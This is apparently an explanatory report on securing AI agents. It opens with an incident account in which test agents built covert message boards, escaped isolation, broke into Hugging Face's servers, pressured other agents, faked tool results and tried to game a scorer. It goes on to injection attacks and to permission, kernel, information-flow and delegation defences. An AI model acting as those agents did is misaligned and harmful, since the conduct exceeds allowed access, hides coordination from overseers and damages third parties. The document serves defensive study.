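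A different problem arises when an agent reads a post and follows a malicious instruction in it. This can happen even on a site with perfect database security, because the site is designed for posting text. The two problems can also combine. Someone with a stolen token can post under the name of an agent that others trust, and the readers' runtimes would have no way to detect the impersonation. Better database security would prevent the impersonation, but the readers would still be open to injections from the attacker's own accounts.

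### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the latter with one from Redwood Research. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of a model, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate, for the analysis.

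The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to exploit a known vulnerability in a program. To prove success, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents could also install software packages from Artifactory, an internal store. Many agents shared the same copy, which did not keep their activity separate. The timeline combines the two reports.

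| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 13 May | Other agents find such notes and begin to leave their own. They use the login that OpenAI gave them and exploit no vulnerability. |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and find that agents are using Artifactory as a message board. They let the test continue. |
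| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI replaces Artifactory, which erases the messages, and removes the shared login. |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave messages. One of them starts the main board with a request for help on an impossible task. |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and posts them on the board. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers. By the afternoon, about 700 are taking part. |
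| 12 July | Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the remaining agents out. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach. |

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

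Ordinary security flaws made the breach possible, including vulnerabilities at both companies and passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. But the agents chose to exploit them. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

### What the board changed

The misbehaviour began before the first note on the board. On 8 May, an agent whose task needed the internet tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. OpenAI reports that by 26 May agents were getting out, partly with information from the board. Other things may also have changed in those weeks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

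Communication most clearly affected how far a single discovery spread. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. Without a way to communicate, each agent would have had to find the method on its own.

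The board also preserved knowledge after an agent's run had ended. The agent that founded it gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Agents also left behind scripts that reported to the board after the agents had submitted their answers, so that others could learn about the scoring program. An isolated agent couldn't have learned this way, because it stops running when it submits.

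Some experiments were worthwhile only for a group. Agents volunteered to damage their own test environments so that the others could see what happened, even though this almost guaranteed that the volunteers would fail. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured those that hesitated.

The agents also began to treat the board as a source of permission. One asked there for consent to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, using credentials found on a hijacked machine. It dropped the plan after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. But an agent with a riskier proposal waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. One agent's reason for continuing the attack was "task impossible, peers doing it." METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

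The board also spread mistakes, which can do damage even when no agent is malicious. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on ways to fool the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

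### The agents' own signatures

On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages. Each published a public key next to its name and signed its later posts, so that others could check the signatures against the key. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages.

The scheme's cryptography worked, so a valid signature showed that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name. The scheme didn't verify that first claim. One agent considered whether to check a signature, ran the script without checking, and then reported that it had acted on a signed authorisation. Checking would have confirmed who sent the order but wouldn't have made it legitimate, because no agent on the board had authority from OpenAI to approve an attack.

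### What remains uncertain

METR thinks the agents using the board reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. No experiment tests this by running the same agents without a board. METR also says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They sometimes overwrote each other's work, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. The sudden stop on 12 July makes the effect of coordination harder to judge, because METR doesn't know what caused the stop or whether the agents would otherwise have succeeded.

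The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents described an action without making clear that the action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no outright lies but can't rule them out. The accounts of motive are therefore less reliable than the message counts. For example, 97 of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour reportedly wanted information about the scorer, but METR did not have time to check those classifications in detail.

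The records may also be incomplete. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, although the ones METR found were small and obvious tests. Before OpenAI copied the messages, agents also gained administrator access to the system that held the board, but METR thinks it unlikely that they altered many messages.

It is also unclear why the agents cooperated so readily. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that this habit carried over to improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind rose sharply. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it. METR's investigation did not cover training, and it did not verify OpenAI's report. The two accounts also differ on how many credentials an agent found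 on 10 July, with OpenAI counting 14 and METR two.

### Restricting channels without losing cooperation

OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. Its official tool lets an agent start a few sub-agents, divide a task among them and collect their results. Much of the value of agent systems depends on such exchanges. Even on the improvised board, agents debunked each other's wrong predictions and occasionally vetoed a harmful plan. But their communication there also gave hundreds of agents a working attack within hours.

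Operators can reasonably start by asking whether the tasks require communication at all. Agents taking separate copies of a test don't need to talk to each other, so isolating them sacrifices little cooperation. But isolation also means giving up some of the benefits of shared services. If each agent had its own package store, for example, the operator would have to download and keep many copies of the same software.

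Closing one channel may not stop agents from communicating. OpenAI's changes of 5 and 6 July erased the old board, and within three days agents had built another that used folder names instead of files. They also passed messages through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. During the July clean-up, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and it later removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. An operator that wants to isolate agents from each other has to look for everything that one agent can change and another can see.

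Monitoring can catch channels that the operator has overlooked, if someone acts on the alarm. OpenAI says that its current system, which examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it makes this claim in hindsight about a known incident. Staff had seen the earlier board on 27 June and decided not to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as part of a wider pattern of missed warnings. Reading the messages directly may not help much, because the agents wrote in dense abbreviations that even METR's investigators struggled to interpret.

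The operator can give agents that need to cooperate an official channel with a fixed membership and keep its log where the agents can't change it. The receiving agent's runtime should treat a message as information, and a request from another agent shouldn't give the receiver any new permissions. Agents could still send each other results and point out mistakes, but some useful work would be slower because an agent that needed wider access would have to ask a person or a separate control system.

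These controls are hardest to apply when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. OpenAI could shut down the board because it owned the servers and all the agents. A company whose purchasing agent reads a public board can't remove a malicious post or stop other people's agents from repeating it. It can only decide whether its own agent reads the board and what that agent can do afterwards.

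## Permissions and where they are enforced

An agent's permissions limit what it can do after it reads a malicious message. A permission allows a subject to perform an action on a resource, often under conditions. For example, a permission might allow an e-mail agent (the subject) to read (the action) the messages in Maria's inbox (the resource) on working days (the condition).

Suppose Maria asks this agent every morning to summarise her inbox and e-mail her the summary. In one of today's messages, a stranger asks the agent to forward a contract from an older message to an outside address. The model follows the request and issues the tool call. Whether the contract leaves the company now depends on how Maria granted the agent its authority and where the system checks the call.

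### Three ways to grant authority

In the simplest arrangement, the agent **inherits Maria's authority** by using her login. The mail server confirms that Maria may forward the contract and sends it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that such an agent has a person's access but doesn't use it as a person would. Maria might open ten messages and ignore the stranger's, while the agent can load every message she has ever received directly into the model's context. Microsoft compares using most agent frameworks to running every program as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine.

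Under this approach, each resource has an **access-control list** of who may do what with it. The agent has its own account, and the lists allow it to read Maria's inbox and send mail, but not to open her other files. However, the contract is in the inbox, and the agent has to send mail to deliver the summary, so forwarding the contract passes both checks. An administrator could allow the agent to write only to Maria, but then it couldn't answer a customer when she wanted it to.

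A **capability** is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a specific right to it. For the morning summary, the runtime could give the agent one token to read today's messages and another to send mail to Maria. The stranger's message can name the contract and the outside address, but it can't supply a token for either, so the agent can't forward the contract even if no part of the system recognises the message as an attack. Choosing the right tokens for each task is difficult. If Maria asks the agent to "deal with my inbox", it may need a token for writing to anyone, which would again allow it to send the contract to the outside address.

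### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. University of Texas lecture slides with the same title explain what went wrong. The compiler also had to record each user's computing time in a billing file, which ordinary users couldn't change. An attacker named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

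The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, the user's and the system's. It was confused because it used the system's authority to carry out the user's request. According to GNU's *confused deputy*, the problem can arise when designation and authorisation are separate. Here the attacker designated the billing file by naming it, and the compiler's own rights authorised the write. With capabilities, the attacker would have had to hand over a token for the debugging file, and he had none for the billing file.

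Maria's agent has the same problem as the compiler. The stranger names the contract, and the agent uses Maria's rights to forward it. The agent's problem is harder to fix, because the compiler's code had a fixed place for the file name that the user supplied. A model's context has no such place, and its tool call doesn't record whether Maria or the stranger suggested the address. Capabilities therefore help only if something outside the model decides which ones to hand over or tracks where each value came from.

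### What each layer can check

A system can check the forward in several places.

| Place of the check | What it can take into account | What it misses | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything in the context, including the purpose of the task | Any case in which the model doesn't comply | Anyone whose text reaches the context |
| Tool | The details of its own calls | The same effect through another tool | The tool's developer, and an agent that can edit the tool's settings |
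| Agent runtime | Every tool call and the order of the calls | What a program does after a tool call has started it | The operator, and any code in the same process |
| Operating-system kernel | Files, processes and network connections, including those of child programs | The reason for an action, and its effects inside a remote service | The machine's administrator |
| Virtual machine | Whatever crosses the machine's border | Everything inside the machine | The operator of the host |

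The lower layers are harder to alter, but they have less information about the task. For Maria's contract, the kernel and the virtual machine are of little use because the proper summary and the improper forward both travel over an encrypted connection to the same mail server. The mail tool or the runtime could stop the forward by checking the recipient against a list. But if the agent also has a shell, it could write a script that sends the mail, and the runtime would receive only the command that starts the script. The kernel could then block all network access for the script.

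Some rules apply to sequences of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a contract and to write to an outside address, but not to write to that address after reading the contract. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that systems therefore need to evaluate the whole trace as well as check single actions against policy.

For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents and found 1,361 rules in them. About 17 percent concerned only reasoning or style, such as a request to explain changes first. Another 38 percent required inspecting the contents of a file. A kernel could check compliance with another 29 percent from a single event, such as a push to the main branch. The remaining 16 percent depended on several events, such as running the tests before committing code. So a kernel could in principle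 enforce about 45 percent of the rules, at least in software development.

Most rules also omit details needed to enforce them. For example, "Run the full test suite" doesn't specify which command to run. Of the 1,127 rules that a system could observe being followed or broken, only 26.4 percent could be enforced as written. The others required knowledge of the project or the current task.

### A comparison of tool checks and kernel checks

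ActPlane lets an agent translate rules into a small formal language, and the Linux kernel then enforces them. For instance, a rule can block a commit unless the tests have run successfully since the program started. Because a manipulated agent could write itself permissive rules, ActPlane loads the operator's rules before the agent starts and allows the agent only to add restrictions to them.

Zheng and colleagues compared five systems on 190 recorded traces of coding work based on 38 rules. Each rule had two traces that complied with it and three that broke it, one directly, one inside a script, and one behind a harmless-looking command. A violation counted as resolved only if the agent complied after the system intervened.

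| System | Where it checks | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant traces left alone (of 76) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | Tool calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4 |
| Pattern rules | Tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3 |
| FIDES | Tool calls, with information-flow labels | 41 | 52 | 48.9 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Kernel | 27 | 75 | 53.7 |
| ActPlane | Kernel | 86 | 58 | 75.8 |

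The overall gap depends as much on the test's mix of violations as on the systems. Two-thirds of the violations took an indirect route that checks on tool calls can't follow, and all five systems did about equally well on the direct ones. How much better a kernel check is in practice depends on how often agents take indirect routes, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

The two versions of ActPlane both detected about three quarters of the violations, but their effects on the agent differed sharply. When the kernel returned only a generic refusal, the agent then complied in 31.4 percent of the detected cases. When it returned a message such as "commit without tests; run npm test first", the agent complied in 97.7 percent. With only a generic refusal, the model evidently has to guess what to do next, and it may try another way round the rule. The explanations also seem to have a drawback,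 because the version that gave them wrongly interfered with 18 compliant traces, compared with one for the version that didn't. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to overly broad rules, which doesn't obviously explain the difference.

The slowdown from kernel checks is a weak objection to using them. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9 percent to the running time of an agent's recorded actions and 6.5 percent to that of a Linux kernel build, which is a much heavier load. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so slightly slower actions have little effect on its total running time.

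In a second test, on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks with a harmful side effect, agents without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the 28 it missed took effect inside another service, such as a change to a database, where the kernel's checks didn't reach. ActPlane also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had gone safely without it. The test is easier than Maria's case in one respect, because a model wrote the rules from the task description, which often named the dangerous action, whereas the stranger's request arrives after the work has begun.

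### Microsoft's toolkit

The most prominent product built around runtime checks is the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft released as open-source software in April 2026. Its policy engine is called Agent OS, though it is a library, not an operating system. The engine checks each action against written rules before the action runs. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), 99 percent of these checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Other packages in the toolkit give agents cryptographic identities, verify plugins and can shut down an agent in an emergency.

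Microsoft chose this approach mainly to encourage adoption. The toolkit attaches to extension points that popular agent frameworks already have, so a developer can add it without rewriting the agent. Security that requires a new platform may be stronger, but many developers won't install it. Microsoft also observes that the rules for one agent are often scattered across prompts, application code, content classifiers and policy engines. In a later module, the Agent Control Specification, it proposes a portable file that describes how to evaluate and enforce those rules.

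The toolkit trades a stronger boundary for easy installation. Microsoft acknowledges in the toolkit's documentation, as quoted by the security vendor Runtime Guard, that the policy engine and the agents run in the same process. Agentic AI's *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* notes that the documentation also recommends separate containers for agents that need isolation by the operating system.

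*Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, from maxrave.dev, reports the project's own tests, in which agents broke policy in 26.67 percent of cases when the rules were only in a prompt and in none when the toolkit enforced them. The first figure is further evidence that prompts are unreliable. The second is close to what one would expect, since a working engine blocks whatever its rules forbid. It doesn't show that the rules covered everything harmful, or that the engine would keep working if the process it runs in were attacked.

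### AgentKernel

Zou and colleagues designed AgentKernel partly in response to that weakness. They object that any code in the agent's process could change the toolkit's rules or skip its checks. The objection holds for malicious skills that bring their own code. The weakness is less of a problem for an agent that can only send structured requests to remote tools, because an injected sentence can't by itself rewrite the memory of a Python program. Microsoft also describes running the policy engine in a separate container next to the agent, which would protect the rules, although the agent's runtime would still have to check them.

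AgentKernel moves the checks into a separate program. The agent can reach models, tools and stored data only through three narrow interfaces, and the kernel behind them holds the agent's cryptographic keys. A tool call goes through up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules compare the call with the agent's permissions and with the needs that the tool has declared.
2. If the rules don't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's goal, and it may refer the call to a person.
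3. AgentKernel draws up a list of the files and network addresses that this call may use and installs it in the Linux kernel before the tool starts. Any program that the tool launches is subject to the same list.
4. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares a record of what happened with the agent's stated plan, to find steps that the agent skipped, added or only claimed to have taken.

When several parties set permissions, the agent gets only what all of them allow. Zou and colleagues write this as S<sub>eff</sub> = S<sub>dev</sub> ∩ S<sub>ops</sub> ∩ S<sub>ctx</sub>, where the sets on the right come from the developer, the operator and the current context. Suppose the developer of Maria's agent allows it to read and send mail, her company allows it to send mail only to colleagues, and the morning task requires sending mail only to Maria. The agent can then read mail, but can send it only to Maria.

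Zou and colleagues argue that ordinary policy engines fail open, because one careless rule grants too much and no other check limits it. In their design, a careless operator can't exceed the limit that the developer has signed. This helps only if at least one of the three parties sets a tight limit, because the agent's permissions are the intersection of what all three allow. If one party is too strict, the agent can't do its job, and someone will be tempted to loosen the rules for everyone.

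Zou and colleagues also argue that a boundary which agents can't bypass lets operators grant broader access, so that security increases what agents can do. Companies reason this way about employees and contractors, and the argument is plausible here. But so far it rests on the design alone, because they report no measurements of speed or resistance to attack and name both as future work. The trusted part of the system is large and includes language models that can make mistakes, which makes Anderson's demand for verifiability hard to meet. The scheme also depends on the three interfaces being the only way out. If Maria's mail password is also in a file that the agent can read, the four stages may not apply at all.

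### Information-flow control

Checking the recipient of the forwarded contract works only if someone has listed the acceptable recipients. Information-flow control instead checks where the recipient's address came from and who may read the contract. It has three steps.

Each item of data gets an integrity label, which records whether its source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. Maria's request is labeled trusted and the stranger's message untrusted. Only Maria and her lawyer may read the contract.

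**The system carries labels through the computation.** Anything it derives from several items gets the lowest integrity among them, and only those allowed to read every item may read the result. If *a* and *b* go into a result *r*, then integrity(*r*) = min(integrity(*a*), integrity(*b*)) and readers(*r*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*). Maria may therefore read the morning summary, but it is untrusted because the stranger's message went into it.

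**A system can check the labels before an action.** A rule for sending mail might require a trusted address and a recipient who may read everything in the message. This rule would block the forward without anyone having to anticipate the attack, because the address came from the stranger and its owner isn't allowed to read the contract. It would allow the summary, because Maria's address came from her own request and she may read the contents.

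The second step is difficult for a language model because any word of its output could depend on any word of its context. Once the model has read the stranger's message, a cautious system has to treat everything it writes afterwards as untrusted, including the address it chooses for the summary. Zou and colleagues describe the same problem in memory. If a session includes a harmless user preference, a private e-mail and a passage from the web, labelling the whole session makes all three both secret and untrusted, and the agent can hardly use any of them. They propose labelling each stored note according to the passages that support it. This keeps more of the memory usable, but they acknowledge that an attacker who obscures the boundaries between passages could get a note labelled as safer than it is.

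CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids much of this by using two models. A planning model receives only Maria's request and writes a short program that fetches the messages, has each one summarised and sends the result to Maria. A second, quarantined model reads the messages but can't call tools or change the program. The stranger can influence the summary but can't add a step that forwards the contract. CaMeL also labels the program's variables and can check those labels before each tool call.

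### How well these systems work

Most tests of such systems use AgentDojo, a set of simulated e-mail, banking, travel and office tasks with injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) still takes CaMeL as its starting point. It describes CaMeL as much more secure on AgentDojo than defences that filter tools or mark untrusted text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks, and predicts that this drop will shrink as models get better at planning.

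The attacks in AgentDojo give the agent instructions, whereas *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that disguise false data as part of a genuine record. A message might, for example, contain text laid out so that the model takes it for the sender's address. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded in 49.1 percent of cases. CaMeL's separation of the two models reduced this to 25.0 percent, and adding the label checks reduced it only to 23.1 percent. In the attacks that still succeeded, the quarantined model extracted the wrong value, and the program then used it as planned. Another defence, based on randomisation, reduced the rate to 28.7 percent, and agents using it still completed 83.3 percent of tasks when there was no attack.

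*SPA* (2026) extends the idea of planning first to agents that keep data between requests. In one configuration on AgentDojo, with the information-flow checks switched off, attacks succeeded in only 0.4 percent of runs. This suggests that fixing the plan early provides most of the protection against injected instructions, and that labels matter more for other attacks. But when there was no attack, the agent completed just 53.0 percent of its tasks, which is low for an assistant meant for daily use. Some tasks are hard to plan in advance because the next step depends on what a document contains.

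A low rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo is also becoming weaker evidence that a defence works. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that fixed attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, reduced this to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Attacks that adapted to the filter succeeded 8.2 percent of the time. For this model, the filter disrupted ordinary work far more than the fixed attacks would have, though an operator handling large payments might still use it.

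Systems that enforce permissions at a boundary do not depend on detecting the attack, which is their main advantage over filters. Millstone and colleagues built one that sits between the agent and a company's databases. The data owner limits what any agent may receive, and the rules for a particular agent can only tighten that limit. The researchers prove that, under stated conditions, the order of the rules makes no difference. Even so, four of the agents' final answers contained an exact protected value that had never entered the context. An agent can sometimes work out a hidden value from permitted ones, for example by subtracting nine known salaries from the total for ten people. In another trial, an agent learned about hidden records from the number of rows that matched its queries.

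### Asking a person

When the rules don't settle whether to allow an action, the runtime can ask the user. Maria would refuse to send her contract to a stranger if she read the request carefully, but if she has already approved 40 harmless requests that day, she may approve this one without reading it carefully.

Runtime Guard attributes the introduction of Auto Mode to this fatigue. In Auto Mode, a classifier approves routine actions and refers only the doubtful ones to a person. According to the paper, constant prompts had worn users down, and destructive mistakes followed. This is a vendor's explanation, not a measurement. A high approval rate wouldn't prove fatigue either, since most requests are harmless and should be approved. A good test would mix known harmful requests into a normal day's work and count how many of them users approve.

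Approval requests are more useful when they are rare. Suppose Maria's agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. She will see a harmful one about every 20 working days, after approving nearly a thousand others. If the agent asks only before sending an attachment to a new address, it might ask twice a day. The same harmful request would then be one of about 40, and she would have more reason to look at each.

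Irreversible actions are the natural candidates for human approval. Maria can retrieve a message that the agent moved to the wrong folder, but she can't make a contract confidential again after a stranger has read it. Zheng and colleagues' study also suggests that fairly few rules need a person's judgement. Only 9.4 percent of the observable rules depended on the current task, for example because they forbade something "without approval". Fixed checks could handle many of the others once someone had filled in the details.

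Neither "irreversible" nor "unusual" has a clear boundary, though. An e-mail can't be undone once the recipient has read it, so an agent that answers customers would still need approval for every reply. An attacker can make a harmful action look ordinary by having the agent send the contract in the body of a reply to an existing contact whose account the attacker controls. A classifier that decides what is unusual will sometimes mistake an unusual action for an ordinary one, and then nobody is asked to approve it.

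A permission request is more helpful when it includes the details Maria needs to judge the action. "Allow the agent to send an e-mail?" gives her almost none. A runtime that tracks sources could show her that the agent wants to send the contract to an address that appears only in a message from an unknown sender. Using information-flow labels to inform Maria seems better than using them to block every doubtful action, because she can overrule a label that is too cautious.

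### Harmful uses of allowed actions

The more freedom a user gives an agent, the fewer actions a permission can rule out. *AutoDojo* compared banking tasks by how much the user had left open. With Gemini-2.5-Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user let the agent choose the action, and 13.9 percent of the time when the user had specified everything. These were failures of the model, not of a permission system, but permission systems face the same difficulty. The runtime can check a payment against exact instructions, but permission to pay whatever is due would also cover an invoice on which a fraudster has changed the account number.

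Even the tightest permissions in Maria's case leave the stranger a way to harm her. Suppose his message, instead of asking for the contract, claims to come from the lawyer's office and gives a false new date for the signing. The agent reads the message and sends Maria a summary, which is all that its two tokens allow, and she misses the signing. The system could have prevented this only if it had had the correct date.

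## Delegation from people to agents and between agents

Maria's mail agent did all its work itself, but many agents hand part of a job to another agent, which then needs some of the user's authority. Suppose Maria asks an AI travel agent to arrange a trip to a conference. She lets it read her calendar and spend up to 500 dollars until Friday. The travel agent asks another company's booking agent to buy the flight, and the booking agent calls a payment service. The payment service has never dealt with Maria, yet it has to decide whether to charge her card.

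### Identity, authentication, authorisation and accountability

The payment service first needs to know the booking agent's identity, or which agent is making the request. Authentication is proof of that identity, usually a cryptographic signature that only this agent can produce. Authorisation defines what the agent may do, such as charge Maria's card for one flight. Accountability defines who is responsible if the ticket is to the wrong city.

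*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a right for a limited time. For example, if Maria lets an AI travel agent spend her money through Friday, it can't spend any after that, but someone is still responsible for what it bought on Thursday.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, relate delegation to AI agents to the law of agency. A court can hold a person to a deal that a representative made without permission if the other side reasonably believed the representative had permission. It is uncertain how this doctrine applies to AI agents. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from the chatbot on its website, and lost, but that case involved one company and its own chatbot. When the agents in a chain belong to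 different companies, contracts between them would have to settle much of the question.

It isn't obvious what counts as one agent, since thousands of copies of the same program may be running at once. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, or running piece of software, and requires exactly one stable identifier for each. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, proposes adding details such as the model and its version. A service could then refuse a version with a known fault. But these details are a poor guide to what an agent will do next, because its identifier, model and version stay the same after it reads a malicious web page.

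### Delegation and impersonation

The simplest way to let the travel agent buy a ticket is to give it Maria's password for the airline's website. The airline then records that Maria logged in and bought a ticket. This is impersonation, because the agent appears to be her. With delegation, the agent is identified as acting for Maria, and the airline records who granted the authority and which agent used it. That record would help if Maria disputed the charge. The airline could also block a faulty agent without locking Maria out of her account.

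Agents often impersonate their users because OAuth, the usual standard for granting access, is poorly suited to agents. For example, to let a calendar application read an itinerary from an airline, the user logs in and approves a list of permissions called scopes. An authorisation server then issues an access token, which the application presents to the airline.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that the user is present to consent and that only one step separates the application from the service. An AI agent that books travel may break both assumptions by working overnight and calling several services in a row. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a broad API key (a fixed password for programs). Both make it hard to establish afterwards who did what.

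The OpenID white paper recommends tokens that identify Maria as the subject and the travel agent as the actor. These tokens don't help when an agent operates a browser as a person would, because the website receives ordinary clicks from Maria's account. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let the company behind such an agent sign the agent's web requests. A website could then recognise a known agent platform, but the signature wouldn't show what Maria had allowed.

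### Following one chain

In a well-designed chain, each grant is narrower than the one before it.

| Grant | Calendar | Spending | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria to the travel agent | Read | Up to 500 dollars on travel | Friday at midnight |
| Travel agent to the booking agent | None | One flight, up to 320 dollars | Thursday at noon |
| Booking agent to the payment service | None | One payment of 290 dollars to the airline | In ten minutes |

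AgentKernel's intersection rule also works along a chain, with each grant taking the place of one party's limits. If G<sub>1</sub> is Maria's grant, G<sub>2</sub> the next and so on, the authority after *n* grants is

A<sub>n</sub> = G<sub>1</sub> ∩ G<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ G<sub>n</sub>

The intersection of several spending limits is the smallest one, here min(500, 320, 290) = 290 dollars, and the intersection of several expiry times is the earliest. The payment service may therefore make one payment of 290 dollars within ten minutes, but it may not read the calendar, although Maria's first grant included calendar access.

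If the travel agent wrote 800 dollars into the second grant by mistake, the booking agent could still spend only min(500, 800) = 500. But the rule doesn't stop the travel agent from passing on all 500 dollars for a flight that costs 290. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore proposes that each agent pass on only what the subtask requires, which it calls privilege attenuation. It also suggests separate permissions for what an agent may grant to others, since an agent that is good at finding flights may be bad at judging which booking agents to trust.

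The intersection protects Maria only if someone checks every grant. If the payment service checks only the last one, the booking agent could write in any amount. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires systems to validate the entire chain and lets them limit its length.

### When a sub-agent inherits everything

It would be simpler for the travel agent to hand its own token to the booking agent, and the purchase would work just as well. But the booking agent, or anyone who manipulated it, could then read Maria's calendar and spend the full 500 dollars. A malicious sentence on an airline's page might lead the booking agent to reveal her medical appointments. With the narrower grant, the same sentence could at most lead it to waste 320 dollars on the wrong flight.

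Inheritance is convenient because nobody has to work out in advance what the sub-agent will need. Li and colleagues found that three coding agents give their sub-agents access this way. Within one program on one machine, the parent and the sub-agent at least have the same owner. In Maria's case, however, inheritance would give a company she has never heard of access to her calendar.

### When two agents spend the same money

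Now suppose the travel agent uses one booking agent for the flight and another for the hotel, and gives each a grant of up to 500 dollars. The first buys a flight for 450 dollars and the second books a room for 400. Each payment is within the limit of every grant in its chain, but together they cost Maria 850 dollars.

The intersection rule fails here because money gets used up. A spending limit applies to a total, but neither chain contains a record of what the other has spent, so *n* such agents could together spend *n* × 500 dollars. Copying the right to read a calendar does no further harm, because reading it uses nothing up.

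The travel agent could divide the money, say 320 dollars for the flight and 180 for the hotel. That keeps the total within 500 dollars without further communication, but it would block a 200-dollar room even if the flight had cost only 290. The alternative is a ledger, a shared record that every payment has to go through. The ledger has to set the money aside before approving a payment, because otherwise two requests made in the same second could both be approved against the same 500 dollars. It also has to be online whenever an agent makes a payment. Kumar (2026), a draft on giving agents narrower OAuth tokens, explicitly leaves payments and budget ledgers to separate specifications, so a system could follow the draft correctly and still let Maria's agents overspend.

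### When the user withdraws the first grant

On Wednesday morning, Maria cancels her trip and withdraws the travel agent's authority. But the booking agent already has a token that is valid until noon on Thursday. If the payment service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will still charge her card. South's white paper describes revoking authority along such delegation chains as a largely unsolved problem.

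Checking with the authorisation server before every payment would stop the charge but make the whole chain depend on that server. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard, instead lets services notify each other of events such as a withdrawn grant. This works only for services that take part and act on the notice. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes real-time revocation that cascades from each agent to those below it.

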